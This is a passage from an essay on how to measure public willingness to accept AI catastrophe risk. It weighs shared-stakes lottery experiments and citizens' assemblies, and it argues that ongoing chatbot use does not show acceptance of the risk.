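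Lotteries for small sums can copy the structure of the gamble. An experimenter could give each member of a group $50 and let them vote on a bet with a 90% chance of adding $5 to everybody's money and a 10% chance of taking $45 from everybody. The bet is fair, because 90% of $5 equals 10% of $45. As with AI, the whole group bears the outcome, including those who voted no. Comparing groups that voted with real money to groups that voted hypothetically would show whether people overstate or understate their caution in hypothetical votes on a shared risk, which the experiments on goose permits and on lotteries leave unsettled. Applying the result to extinction would still be speculative, since people in Holt and Laury's experiment grew more cautious as the real stakes rose.

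In a citizens' assembly, a government or research group picks residents by lot to hear evidence, discuss it for several days and make recommendations. Members have time to think about the medicines as well as the danger. If a government has promised to respond, each of 100 members has far more influence than a voter in a national ballot, so a vote cast to express a feeling is more likely to affect the outcome. But members don't live with the consequences of their choice unless the government adopts their advice. With only 100 people, chance differences in who is picked could move the result by ten points. Members also influence one another, and Johnston and colleagues report the same criticism of focus groups. An assembly is most useful as an addition to the survey. Members could answer the specimen question before and after the discussion, and a large shift would suggest that ordinary respondents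 haven't yet worked out what they want.

### Why using a chatbot doesn't show that someone accepts the risk

People's continued use of AI does not show that they accept the risk they describe when they tell pollsters that it could destroy humanity. Revealed preference works when a person's choice changes what happens to her. Someone who takes a dangerous job for higher pay raises his own chance of dying and could lower it by resigning, but a chatbot user faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not she uses the chatbot.

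Suppose a billion people use chatbots, and the risk of catastrophe would fall by five percentage points if they all stopped. One user's share of that reduction is one in 20 billion. If she values her own life at $10 million, her share is worth a twentieth of a cent to her. If the chatbot saves her a minute a day, she is right to keep using it, but she could still vote for a law that banned it for everyone.

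Concern for others adds little to the sum. If she would pay $1 per life to save eight billion strangers, her share of the cut in risk is worth 40 cents to her. We could infer much about her view of the risk from her continued use of the chatbot only if she cared a good deal more than that about strangers and believed that one cancelled subscription affects what companies build.

Many users want tighter control. In the survey that Lagonsin describes, 40% of Australians said they had already adopted AI but would be more comfortable using it if governance improved. Their use shows that they find AI worth having at the current level of risk, which they can't change, but not what level they would choose. Similarly, cancelling a subscription in protest doesn't show that someone would vote for a delay costing her household $3,000 a year.
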